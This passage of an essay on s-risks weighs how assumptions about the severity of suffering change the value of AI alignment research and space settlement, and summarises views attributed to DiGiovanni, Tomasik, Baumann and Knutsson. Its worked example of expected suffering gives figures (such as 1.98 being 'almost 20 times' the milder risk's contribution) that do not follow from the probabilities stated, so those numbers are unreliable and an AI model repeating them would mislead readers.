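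AI alignment shows most clearly why the severity scale matters. Suppose a research programme leaves fewer AIs indifferent to suffering, which reduces the probability of a milder s-risk from 10% to 8%. But near misses and cruel owners raise the probability of an extreme one from 0.1% to 0.12%. On the shallow scale, the programme reduces expected suffering by 0.015. On the even scale, it makes no difference. On the steep scale, it increases expected suffering by 1.98, almost 20 times the milder risk's original contribution. Alignment research may reduce both risks, but anyone who thinks it increases the extreme one has to decide how much worse that tier is before judging the research.

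Similar conflicts arise over space settlement. Settling other planets could let people help any wild animals there, but it would also give settlers the means to cause much more suffering. DiGiovanni therefore prefers to make future settlers more willing to help animals, without making settlement more likely. Like Tomasik, he would rather compromise with supporters of settlement than see both sides waste resources on opposing campaigns.

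Baumann thinks the most important task may be to build a community that knows about s-risks and can act when more information is available. Such a community could work on either milder or extreme outcomes, which is useful while nobody knows the right severity scale. But waiting achieves nothing if the decisive events happen before the community is ready.

Knutsson looks for work that would also help people who are suffering now. He suggests helping victims of wars of aggression in ways that strengthen their defences, since this relieves suffering today and may discourage future aggressors. He also recommends encouraging compassion, which could help with both milder and extreme s-risks, and contentment, which might reduce milder s-risks in particular by making people less eager to create ever more beings.
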